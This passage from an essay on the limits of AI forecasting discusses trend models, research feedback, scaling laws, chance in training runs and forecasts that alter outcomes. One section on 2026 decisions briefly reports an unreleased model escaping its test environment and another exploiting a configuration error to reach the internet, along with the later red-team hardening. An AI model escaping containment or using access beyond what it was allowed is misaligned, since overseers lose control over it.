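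| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years | Mostly structural |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | Inputs from outside the model |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year | Structural |

The second row includes the faulty multiplier formula and a more basic omission. The old model assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so if AI permanently doubled research effort, progress would also be permanently twice as fast. Its makers had not realised they were assuming this. So about three of the five years come from the model's structure and about one from its parameters. The AI Futures Project says the modelling changes moved its views more than new evidence about AI did.

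In other models, errors in the parameters can matter just as much as errors in the structure. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that several key parameters were far off in the Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model by Davidson that also included AI's help with research. They say that correcting them moves the model's median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

The effects of errors in a model's structure and in its parameters depend on each other. Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve in the new model with a plain exponential and left his other parameters alone. His date for an automated coder, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, became five years later, moving to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the date became 2030. The parameter change cancelled most of the effect of the structural change, so a forecaster who tests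 them one at a time could misjudge both.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A trend line describes how fast AI has improved but not why. A causal model is meant to include the reasons, and the most important one for long forecasts is feedback, in which better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI. Whether this leads to ever faster progress depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

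Suppose that AI does all the research on its own successors, and consider how long it takes to double the speed of that research. After one doubling, work gets done twice as fast, but the easiest improvements have gone, so the next doubling needs more work. If it needs x times as much work as the last one, it takes

b = x / 2

times as long. When x is 1.4, b is 0.7 and each doubling is quicker than the one before. When x is 2.4, b is 1.2 and each doubling is slower. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months in the first case and 45 months in the second. In the first case, the speed of research would also become infinite after 20 months. No real process can do that, so the equation must fail at some point before then, but it does not show where.

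The AI 2027 model had a b of about 0.7. In its successor, the median is 1.2 when the only thing improving is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The AI Futures Project is very unsure of this number, and b came out below 1 in 38% of its simulations. Strictly speaking, b is a parameter, but moving it from one side of 1 to the other has the same effect as replacing a curve that flattens with one that shoots upwards. In a model with feedback, a modest parameter error can therefore do as much damage as a structural one. (Growth in computing power would still speed things up even if b were above 1.)

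Faster thinking may also not help much if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Economists often represent this with an equation in which two inputs can partly replace each other:

R = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, K is computing power and L is research labour, including work by AI. All three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, output rises 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour would raise it above 2. Feedback could be explosive in the first case but would soon stall in the second.

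In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, a measure of how readily labour can replace computing power, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline version, labour could readily replace computing power. In a second version, which assumed that experiments on the most advanced models need more computing power as the models grow, it could not. Because the result depends on that assumption, more precise figures on staff and chips would not resolve the disagreement. Researchers would first have to work out whether small experiments can take the place of large ones.

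The AI Futures Model partly matches the second version, since improvements in coding matter less and less in it as limited computing power holds up experiments. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also added the delay from training runs, because a company gets the full benefit of better software only when it trains a new model with it. This change made very fast progress less likely in the forecast.

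The current strength of the feedback is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project measures it partly by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, the average answer was 4, which is probably too high because employees may overrate their own product. Kokotajlo estimates 2. These figures cover only programming, and the speed-up in research as a whole is smaller if experiments are the bottleneck.

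The group has a simple model that converts uplift into a date. It assumes that the amount of uplift above 1 grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's values, that amount doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Starting from an uplift of 2, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from 4 would take 13 months, and starting from 1.04 would take 44. Here the forecast does depend heavily on the starting measurement, because subtracting 1 turns the modest difference between 1.04 and 2 into a 25-fold one. Nobody has measured uplift nearly as well as METR measures time horizons.

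The full model can now use time horizons, coding uplift or company revenue to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be, because the methods share most of the same model, including its treatment of feedback, and an error in the shared parts would shift all three dates together. The same people also chose the parameters for each method. The AI Futures Project admits that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his parameters.

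### From a benchmark to an event

The two main forecasters behind the AI 2027 model disagreed by a factor of 80 about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic thought a horizon of one and a half months would be enough, while Lifland thought it would have to be ten years. The gap is 6.3 doublings, which would take more than two years if horizons double every four months.

Forecasters also change their minds. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change was a judgment about what the measurements mean, and on an exponential with a four-month doubling time it alone brings the date forward by more than six months. In the same update he shortened his estimate of the doubling time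 from 5.5 months to 4, mainly because of METR's new data. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

This judgment matters more for some curves than for others. The table shows how many months the earlier example, which starts at 12 hours, takes to reach each of three possible requirements.

| Required horizon | Doubles every 4 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 30 | 22 |
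| 3 working years | 36 | 24 |
| 10 working years | 43 | 27 |

On the accelerating curve, a tenfold error in the required horizon shifts the forecast by only five months, because the horizon passes through large values quickly. On the exponential, the same error shifts it by 13 months. The accelerating curve reduces the effect of errors in both the starting horizon and the required horizon, so the forecast may look more robust than it is.

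The required horizon is a parameter, but it rests on the structural assumption that an AI with a long enough horizon on METR's tasks could replace a company's programmers. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. An AI could succeed at very long tasks of METR's tidy kind and still be unable to replace the programmers. This is one reason the group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is closer to the event being forecast, though much harder to measure.

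The wording of the event can have an even larger effect. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but 69 years seems a long time for that. Asking about the same event in different ways shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years, so part of the gap may reflect how people respond to questions rather than what they believe about AI. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement between forecasters. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. They recommend that independent bodies test influential forecasting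 models by challenging their main assumptions. The AI 2027 model got some of this scrutiny from titotal, who did the work in their spare time and received a $500 reward.

Some events have no useful trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent but badly for tasks it cannot yet do at all. Programming, mathematics and answering questions were among the most important abilities of AI systems in 2025. No trend line from 2016 would have included them, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng did not mention them in his 2016 table of what AI could and could not do.

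Erdil finds the same weakness in a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to AI (about 20%), the share of that work worth automating (about 23%), and the resulting cost saving (about 15%). The arithmetic is sound, and better measurements of the three figures might change the answer by a factor of two or three. But the calculation assumes that AI will keep doing roughly the kinds of task it did in 2024, so it leaves out the tasks from which Erdil expects most of the gains.

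For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that the tasks are possible with a known amount of computation. Developers lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most about 10⁴⁵ basic operations, and AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil assumes that the amount needed to find such a method is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between the developers' total and evolution's maximum. He expects the developers' total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers 3 of the 15 factors of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ and so gives a 20% chance of finding the method by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true chance is probably higher, because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

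The starting measurement in this calculation is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, but that uncertainty hardly affects the result. If developers have used only 10²⁶ operations, the result falls from 20% to 16%. It depends far more on the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely, which no measurement of today's AI can test.

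## Discoveries and chance as limits that better models cannot remove

AI forecasts could go wrong even with perfect measurements and the right curve, because AI progress depends partly on discoveries nobody has made yet and partly on chance, such as whether a particular training run goes well. If AI forecasts have an intrinsic limit, future discoveries and chance are the main candidates for it.

### Predicting a discovery before anyone makes it

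The philosopher Karl Popper thought he had proved that part of the future is unpredictable. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, in which he wrote that "for strictly logical reasons" nobody can predict the future course of history. His target was the belief that history follows laws which people can use to foretell its next stages. The core of the argument has three steps:

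1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Rational or scientific methods cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Popper defended it by arguing that people cannot know today what they will only find out tomorrow, because anyone who could work out the content of a future theory would already have the theory.

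Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gave a narrower version of the argument, limited to inventions that need a radically new concept. He imagined a Stone Age forecaster predicting that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and has then invented the wheel instead of predicting it.

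Both arguments hold for forecasts that state the content of a discovery, but a forecast can leave the content out. MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that people would have an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years. Similarly, a forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks by 2028 describes what a system will do and leaves open how it will work.

The arguments also do not show that the rate of progress is unpredictable. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 prices, and 82 cents in 2013. Nobody in 1980 could have described all the manufacturing improvements still to come, but the price fell by an average of about 10% a year from then on, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have done well.

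Progress that depends on unpredictable discoveries is easier to forecast when there are many of them. Suppose that equally useful discoveries arrive independently at random, with an average of N a year. The number in a given year typically differs from the average by about √N. If N is 100, progress varies by about 10% from year to year. If N is 1, there is a 37% chance that a given year brings no discovery. AI progress seems to combine many small improvements with a few large ones, such as the method behind OpenAI's o1, so this reasoning alone is not enough to determine how predictable it is.

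### How random shocks add up

Economists have measured the predictability of other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If a bad year leaves the cost 10% higher than expected, later progress starts from the higher cost.

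The forecaster estimates μ as the average change over the last m years and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of one year's shock. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Independent shocks partly cancel, so it is their squares that add up, and τ years of them contribute τK². The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend. Each of the m past changes also contained a shock, so their average has a squared error of K²/m. A forecast τ years ahead multiplies the error in the trend by τ, and so multiplies its square by τ². (Farmer and Lafond also have to estimate K from the same m years. When they measure errors in units of that estimate, the formula gains a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five years of data and close to 1 for long records.)

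The two contributions are equal when τ equals m. In general, future shocks account for m/(m + τ) of the squared error:

| Lead time | Share from shocks, 3 years of data | Share from shocks, 7 years of data | Share from shocks, 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 92% |
| 7 years | 30% | 50% | 83% |

METR's record of time horizons covers about seven years, but if the trend changed in 2024, only about three of those years describe the current trend. In that case, if time horizons behave like Farmer and Lafond's technologies, shocks would cause most of the error in forecasts of less than three years, and error in the estimated trend would cause most of it in longer forecasts. More data would improve the estimate of the trend, but the error from shocks would remain even if the forecaster knew μ exactly, so future shocks are the intrinsic limit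 within this model.

This limit is less severe than the one for weather. In a random walk with a known trend, the error from shocks grows only with the square root of lead time, while the predicted progress grows in proportion to lead time. A forecast 16 years ahead has twice the error of a forecast four years ahead but covers four times as much progress. The range of possible dates widens with lead time, but the forecast still has some value at any lead time.

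### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods that use only earlier data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that were not clearly improving, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. The remaining 53 ranged from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. For each technology and every possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

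The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that part of each year's shock repeats the next year. In their revised model, a shock of size v adds v to the cost in one year and 0.63v in the next, for a total of 1.63v. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly all lead times.

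The match is less impressive than it sounds because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors. When they estimated it from the individual cost records, they got an average of about 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. Still, a single adjustable number fit 20 different lead times at once, which was not guaranteed.

Their selection of technologies may also make progress look more predictable than it was. They used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies were about to stall, and some that stalled early may be among the 13 they dropped. However, they did not remove technologies whose trends changed abruptly, so the measured errors include the effects of those changes.

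They also found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic. Across the 53 technologies, K, the size of a typical shock, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a fast-moving technology, a typical shock therefore equals about nine months of average progress. By the plain formula, shocks alone would make a forecast date four years away wrong by about a year and a half, and estimating the trend from only seven years of data would raise the error to almost two years. The 53 technologies don't include any measure of AI capability, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that chance could matter as much as some of the disputed choices between forecasting models.

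### What a shock may hide

Some shocks in this model may be discoveries that nobody could have foreseen. Others may be new factories, subsidies or shortages that people in the industry knew about in advance. Some are faults in the data. For example, television sets improved a great deal, so a record of their prices understates the progress.

K measures how much variation a simple trend leaves unexplained, so it sets an upper bound on the intrinsic part of that variation. A model that explained some of the shocks would lower K and show that the part it explained was a practical limit. Farmer and Lafond expect this because they think theories of why technologies improve at different rates will lead to better forecasts.

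The autocorrelation seems to make part of each year's shock predictable, because part of the previous year's shock repeats. But when Farmer and Lafond used the autocorrelation in their forecasts, errors fell by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

Adding an obvious cause to the model has not improved forecasts much either. Wright's law holds that costs fall as producers gain experience, so it predicts costs from the total amount produced so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts of both kinds. In the vast majority of cases, their errors had the same sign and a similar size. The two methods use similar information because production tends to grow steadily over time, and other causes might explain more. But forecasters cannot assume that a causal model will remove most shocks.

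### Repeating the same training run

Nobody can rerun the history of AI, but researchers can train the same model many times. Each training run starts with random weights and takes its examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. By changing only the seed, researchers can see how much of the result is due to chance. This is the nearest thing in AI to meteorology's twin experiments, which start from almost equal conditions. Two seeds give unrelated starting weights, so the runs show how much results vary within one training recipe but not how fast a tiny difference grows.

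Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used this method to study abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get bigger. They trained small models, with 200 seeds for each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between.

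This pattern can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose that 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. The chance of success has risen by only 20 percentage points, but the most common result has switched from failure to success, and a researcher who trains one model of each size may see a dramatic jump. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the same data and settings, some seeds produced a sharp jump as models grew and others a fairly smooth improvement.

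Part of the change was abrupt. No model with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers, but at three layers a group of runs succeeded. Most runs still failed until the models were larger, so a single run at each size would have given a misleading idea of when the ability first became possible.

Hundreds of complete training runs would cost too much for larger models. Zhao and colleagues took two versions of Qwen2.5, an existing language model, replaced the weights in their top layers with random ones, and trained them further with 80 different seeds. In one test, multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training data. The runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter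 version learned the format with nearly every seed. The variation in this experiment probably differs from the variation between complete training runs, though the size and direction of the difference are unknown, because most of the model starts out the same each time.

Chance therefore limits forecasts of whether a single run will produce a particular ability. It seems to matter most near the model size at which the ability first becomes possible, and less for larger models. It also matters much less for the average of many abilities. Across the 80 seeds, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, varied smoothly around a single peak and did not split into groups.

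A forecaster can also predict the chance of success even when the result of a single training run is unpredictable. If five companies each make one independent run, and each run has a 30% chance of producing an ability, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A forecast about the best AI system in the world therefore depends less on this kind of luck than a forecast about one company's next model.

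### Forecasting large runs from small ones

Developers regularly use small training runs to predict the results of large ones. The usual formula for the loss, or scaling law, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants that developers estimate from the small runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became.

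Forecasts of loss can be very accurate. Delphi is a series of language models built to test scaling laws. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the models' developers published a forecast of the largest model's loss before training it, and the final loss was within 0.2% of that forecast. The forecast used 1/300 of the computing power of the training run.

People outside AI companies mostly want to know what a model will be able to do, which is harder to predict than its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Some tasks behaved predictably in one study and erratically in another that used the same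 training text.

If chance caused these failures, better methods would not help much. In several cases they have helped a lot:

- Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace much of the unreliability of small runs to poorly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not find a scaling law for the loss at all. With 256 combinations they got an accurate one. Good settings are rarer for small models, so a short search is more likely to miss them. Their largest model had only 268 million parameters.
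- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the records of past models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula.
- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* challenges the view that task performance is unpredictable. It reports that a formula with two adjustable numbers describes accuracy well for models of up to 17 billion parameters, provided that the ratio of training data to model size stays the same.

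The largest improvement came from a way to get information from models that fail hard tests. Small models often score near zero on these tests, so their scores contain no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave the models varying amounts of help, such as part of the solution. Even weak models then scored above zero, and their scores rose smoothly with more help. More help had much the same effect as a larger model, so a single S-shaped curve could describe both. The researchers forecast a large model's score on the original test by setting the amount of help in the fitted equation to zero.

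Across three tests, the new method cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the Delphi series, models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing power were enough to forecast its score on a set of school mathematics problems to within 3 points, while the standard method's forecast was 13 points too low. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which all the models already scored above zero, where the standard method should do better. Even so, much of the apparent unpredictability was a practical limit rather than an intrinsic one.

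The same experiments show how luck in small runs affects a forecast. With one seed for each amount of computing power, the average error on the Delphi series was 10.2 points. Adding seeds, usually for a total of three, and two more sizes of training run reduced it to 3.3 points. Developers can remove this kind of error by doing more small runs. But they normally train their largest model only once, so luck in that final run still makes the forecast uncertain.

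All these methods assume that the large model will use roughly the same recipe as the small ones. They predict what more computing power will achieve with that recipe, but can't predict when somebody will find a better one. Over a few months, the recipe may change little and chance may be a small source of error. Over several years, new recipes probably matter much more than random seeds.

### Whether chance changes the overall path

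A lucky discovery might bring forward everything that follows it, or it might only decide which laboratory makes the discovery first. In the second case, competition between laboratories reduces the effect of chance on timing.

Suppose that five laboratories are looking for the same method and that each would need five years on average to find it alone. If their successes are independent and equally likely at any moment, the first success comes after one year on average. With only four laboratories, it comes after 15 months on average, a delay of just three months.

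OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. If OpenAI had never built o1, another company might have produced something similar fairly soon.

However, the two discoveries were not independent. DeepSeek's researchers knew from o1 that a reasoning model was possible, which made the search much easier to justify. Leading laboratories also read the same papers, hire one another's staff and build on the same basic designs, so they may all succeed with one idea at about the same time and all overlook another for years. If five laboratories shared every assumption, they would provide no more protection against bad luck than one. Similar results within a few months show that methods spread quickly once somebody has shown that they work, but are much weaker evidence that the first demonstration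 would have come at about the same time anyway.

### Prediction beyond human intelligence

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a limit on forecasting that depends on an event, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, rather than on how far ahead the forecast looks. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described this limit as "an opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers had begun to see. He argued that once such an intelligence drives progress, "our models must be discarded". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, collected by Elon University, he called the world after that point "completely unknowable".

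Vinge still forecast the date of the event. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, relying mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He knew that the gap between computers and the human brain was poorly measured. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, closing the smaller gap takes 15 years and closing the larger one takes 50. So people can still try to forecast when they will reach Vinge's wall, though it would make forecasts of later events unreliable.

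He argues for the wall mostly by analogy with the rise of humans among the animals. The underlying idea, which resembles Popper's, is that someone who could predict every idea of a more intelligent mind would have to be at least as intelligent.

A common reply, made by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky among others, is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. An amateur playing chess against the best computer program cannot predict its moves, because an amateur who could would play equally well. But the amateur can predict with near certainty that the program will win, and the program's greater intelligence makes that result easier to predict.

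The reply works for chess because everybody knows the program's goal and the rules never change. Forecasting the result of a more intelligent AI's actions would likewise require knowing its goals and whether anything could stop it. Without that knowledge, a forecaster could still use physical limits, such as the energy available, but these rule out only extreme outcomes. The chess example therefore shows that some forecasts of life beyond Vinge's wall may be possible, but it gives little reason to expect detailed ones.

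Vinge also thought people could see something of what lay beyond the wall. He thought human extinction was possible and that people might influence what happened. He compared the event to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions". That freedom is useful only if people can tell roughly which starting conditions lead to better results, and Vinge admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

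## Human choices and forecasts that change what they predict

AI forecasters have to account for what people decide. Companies decide how much computing power to buy and whether to train a model, and governments decide what to allow. Some of the people who make these decisions also read the forecasts and may change their plans because of them. Weather forecasters can ignore human decisions, because nothing anyone does this week will noticeably change next week's weather.

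### How climate scientists handle choices

Climate scientists study the same atmosphere as weather forecasters, but over decades, which is long enough for emissions of greenhouse gases to matter. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, compared temperature predictions for the twenty-first century from 15 climate models, each run with high, medium and low emissions. They fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 predictions and divided the uncertainty into three parts:

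- Internal variability is the climate's natural fluctuation. They measured it by how far temperatures strayed from the smooth curves.
- Model uncertainty is the disagreement between models that assume the same emissions.
- Scenario uncertainty is the difference that emissions make. They averaged the models within each scenario and measured the spread between the three averages.

They assumed that the parts do not interact, so the total variance t years ahead is

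V + M(t) + S(t)

where V, the internal variability, stays constant while the model part M and the scenario part S grow. In most regions, internal variability accounted for 40% to 60% of the uncertainty about the first decade. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest part almost everywhere. By the ninth, scenario uncertainty was the largest over much of the globe, though models still mattered more near the poles. Emissions matter little at first because their effect is delayed, and the three scenarios gave nearly the same global temperatures until about 2025.

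In AI forecasting, internal variability corresponds to luck in training runs and in the timing of discoveries, model uncertainty to disagreement between growth curves, and scenario uncertainty to decisions about spending, regulation and pauses. The scheme has no separate category for errors in measuring today's AI. The closest thing is Hawkins and Sutton's point that starting a climate model from the observed state of the ocean can reduce the error from internal variability for about a decade.

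The shares probably change much faster for AI. A decision to spend less on new data centres has a delayed effect, as a cut in emissions does, because they take a year or more to build. But a company can stop a training run the day it decides to. Human choices could therefore matter within a year or two rather than after thirty.

The size of the scenario part, S, also depends on which scenarios the analyst includes, and doubling the distance between them would quadruple it. An AI forecaster who included a worldwide ban on training could make human choices the largest source of uncertainty at almost any lead time. Hawkins and Sutton also measured how much predictions differ from one another rather than how wrong they are. If models share a mistake, their predictions will differ too little. This is a bigger danger for AI because the field has few independent models, as Sarma and colleagues point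 out.

### The decisions of 2026

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (TIME, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI said in a statement that the second pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

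A pause of that length hardly affects a forecast. If time horizons double every four months, losing 11 days leaves the horizon 6% lower than it would have been, while METR's interval for a single model's horizon can span a factor of 6.5. Halving the horizon would require every leading developer to stop for four months. Still, such decisions are hard to predict. To predict the September pause, a forecaster in August would have had to foresee both the configuration error and the company's response to it.

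Spending changes more slowly. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how much Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026, much of it in data centres:

| Date of the plans | Planned investment for 2026 |
|---|---|
| January | at least $640 billion |
| July | $720–745 billion |
| October | $720–740 billion |

The October total fell because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, citing late deliveries of capacity from other companies. A forecast based on the January figure would have been about 12% too low, a small error in a year when third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier.

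The year after is much less certain. Bank of America estimates that the big data-centre companies could invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would leave them with a negative cash flow of about $163 billion. They can spend that much only if investors and lenders accept it, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in the first trading session after its latest results.

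### What slower growth in computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a change in spending would matter. In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power, and improvements may get harder to find. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of computing power. Both causes of progress then slow down together:

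growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

If growth in computing power halves, growth in the horizon also halves. At OpenAI, computing power and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so c is close to 1.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the equation to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years, because the 80% horizon starts shorter and more of its growth has to happen during the slow period.

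A slowdown of this kind affects forecasts differently from a pause. The table uses the earlier example of a 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months, and gives the number of months until the horizon reaches each of two targets.

| Scenario | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 | 30 |
| All developers pause for three months | 18 | 33 |
| Growth in computing power halves after one year | 18 | 47 |

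A pause delays every later date by the length of the pause, much like an error in the estimate of today's horizon. Slower growth acts like an error in the doubling time, so its effect is larger for later targets. The two scenarios give indistinguishable dates for the first target, but their dates for the second are more than a year apart.

To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. On a logarithmic scale, horizons rose roughly in a straight line with computing power and levelled off somewhat at the top. This supports the assumed effect of training, but it can't show that better algorithms also depend on computing power, because the algorithms didn't vary within each family.

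That second assumption rules out a future in which AI researchers improve their own software quickly without more chips. If such a future is possible, cutting the growth of computing power would delay AI much less. The dates are less useful than the equation because horizons have grown faster since 2025 than the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from.

### Forecasts that assume a choice

Many forecasters assume what people will decide instead of predicting it. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives dates that assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This leaves uncertainty about human decisions out of the model, but anyone who wants to know what will happen still has to account for it.

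Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by 2029 if nobody restricts AI development, and a 20% chance if governments slow it down. For a reader who thinks a slowdown has a 10% chance, the overall probability is

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

For a reader who puts the chance of a slowdown at 50%, it is 40%. Both readers accept everything the forecaster said.

Conditional forecasts are most useful to people who can influence the condition. Sarma and colleagues argue that policymakers have neglected forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show whether a given policy would change it. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

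Conditional forecasts like these are harder to score, because if the condition fails, the outcome is little evidence of whether the forecast was good. Strictly speaking, OpenAI's pauses mean that AI has already not progressed as fast as was technically feasible, but 11 days would account for very little of a two-year error. A forecaster should therefore state in advance how large a departure from the condition would void the forecast.

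Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as causal claims. Governments may be more likely to restrict AI after it has done something alarming, so AI might be more capable on average in the futures with restrictions than in those without. Even a correct forecast of this pattern would not show that restrictions speed up AI. A policymaker needs to know what effect restrictions would have in given circumstances, which requires a causal model such as the one Whitfill and colleagues built.

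### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can influence the decision it is conditioned on, although conditional forecasts treat the two as separate. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. They also warn that either kind may provoke regulation with unintended effects.

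Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as a description of the past, but the semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for joint planning. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the predicted pace. This shared expectation may have made progress steadier. If so, the long record of Moore's law partly reflects coordination within the industry, and is weaker evidence that technology follows regular trends on its own.

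In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such effects make economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year, showed that this does not follow. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the argument in its simplest form. Let x be the published forecast and R(x) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

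R(x) = x

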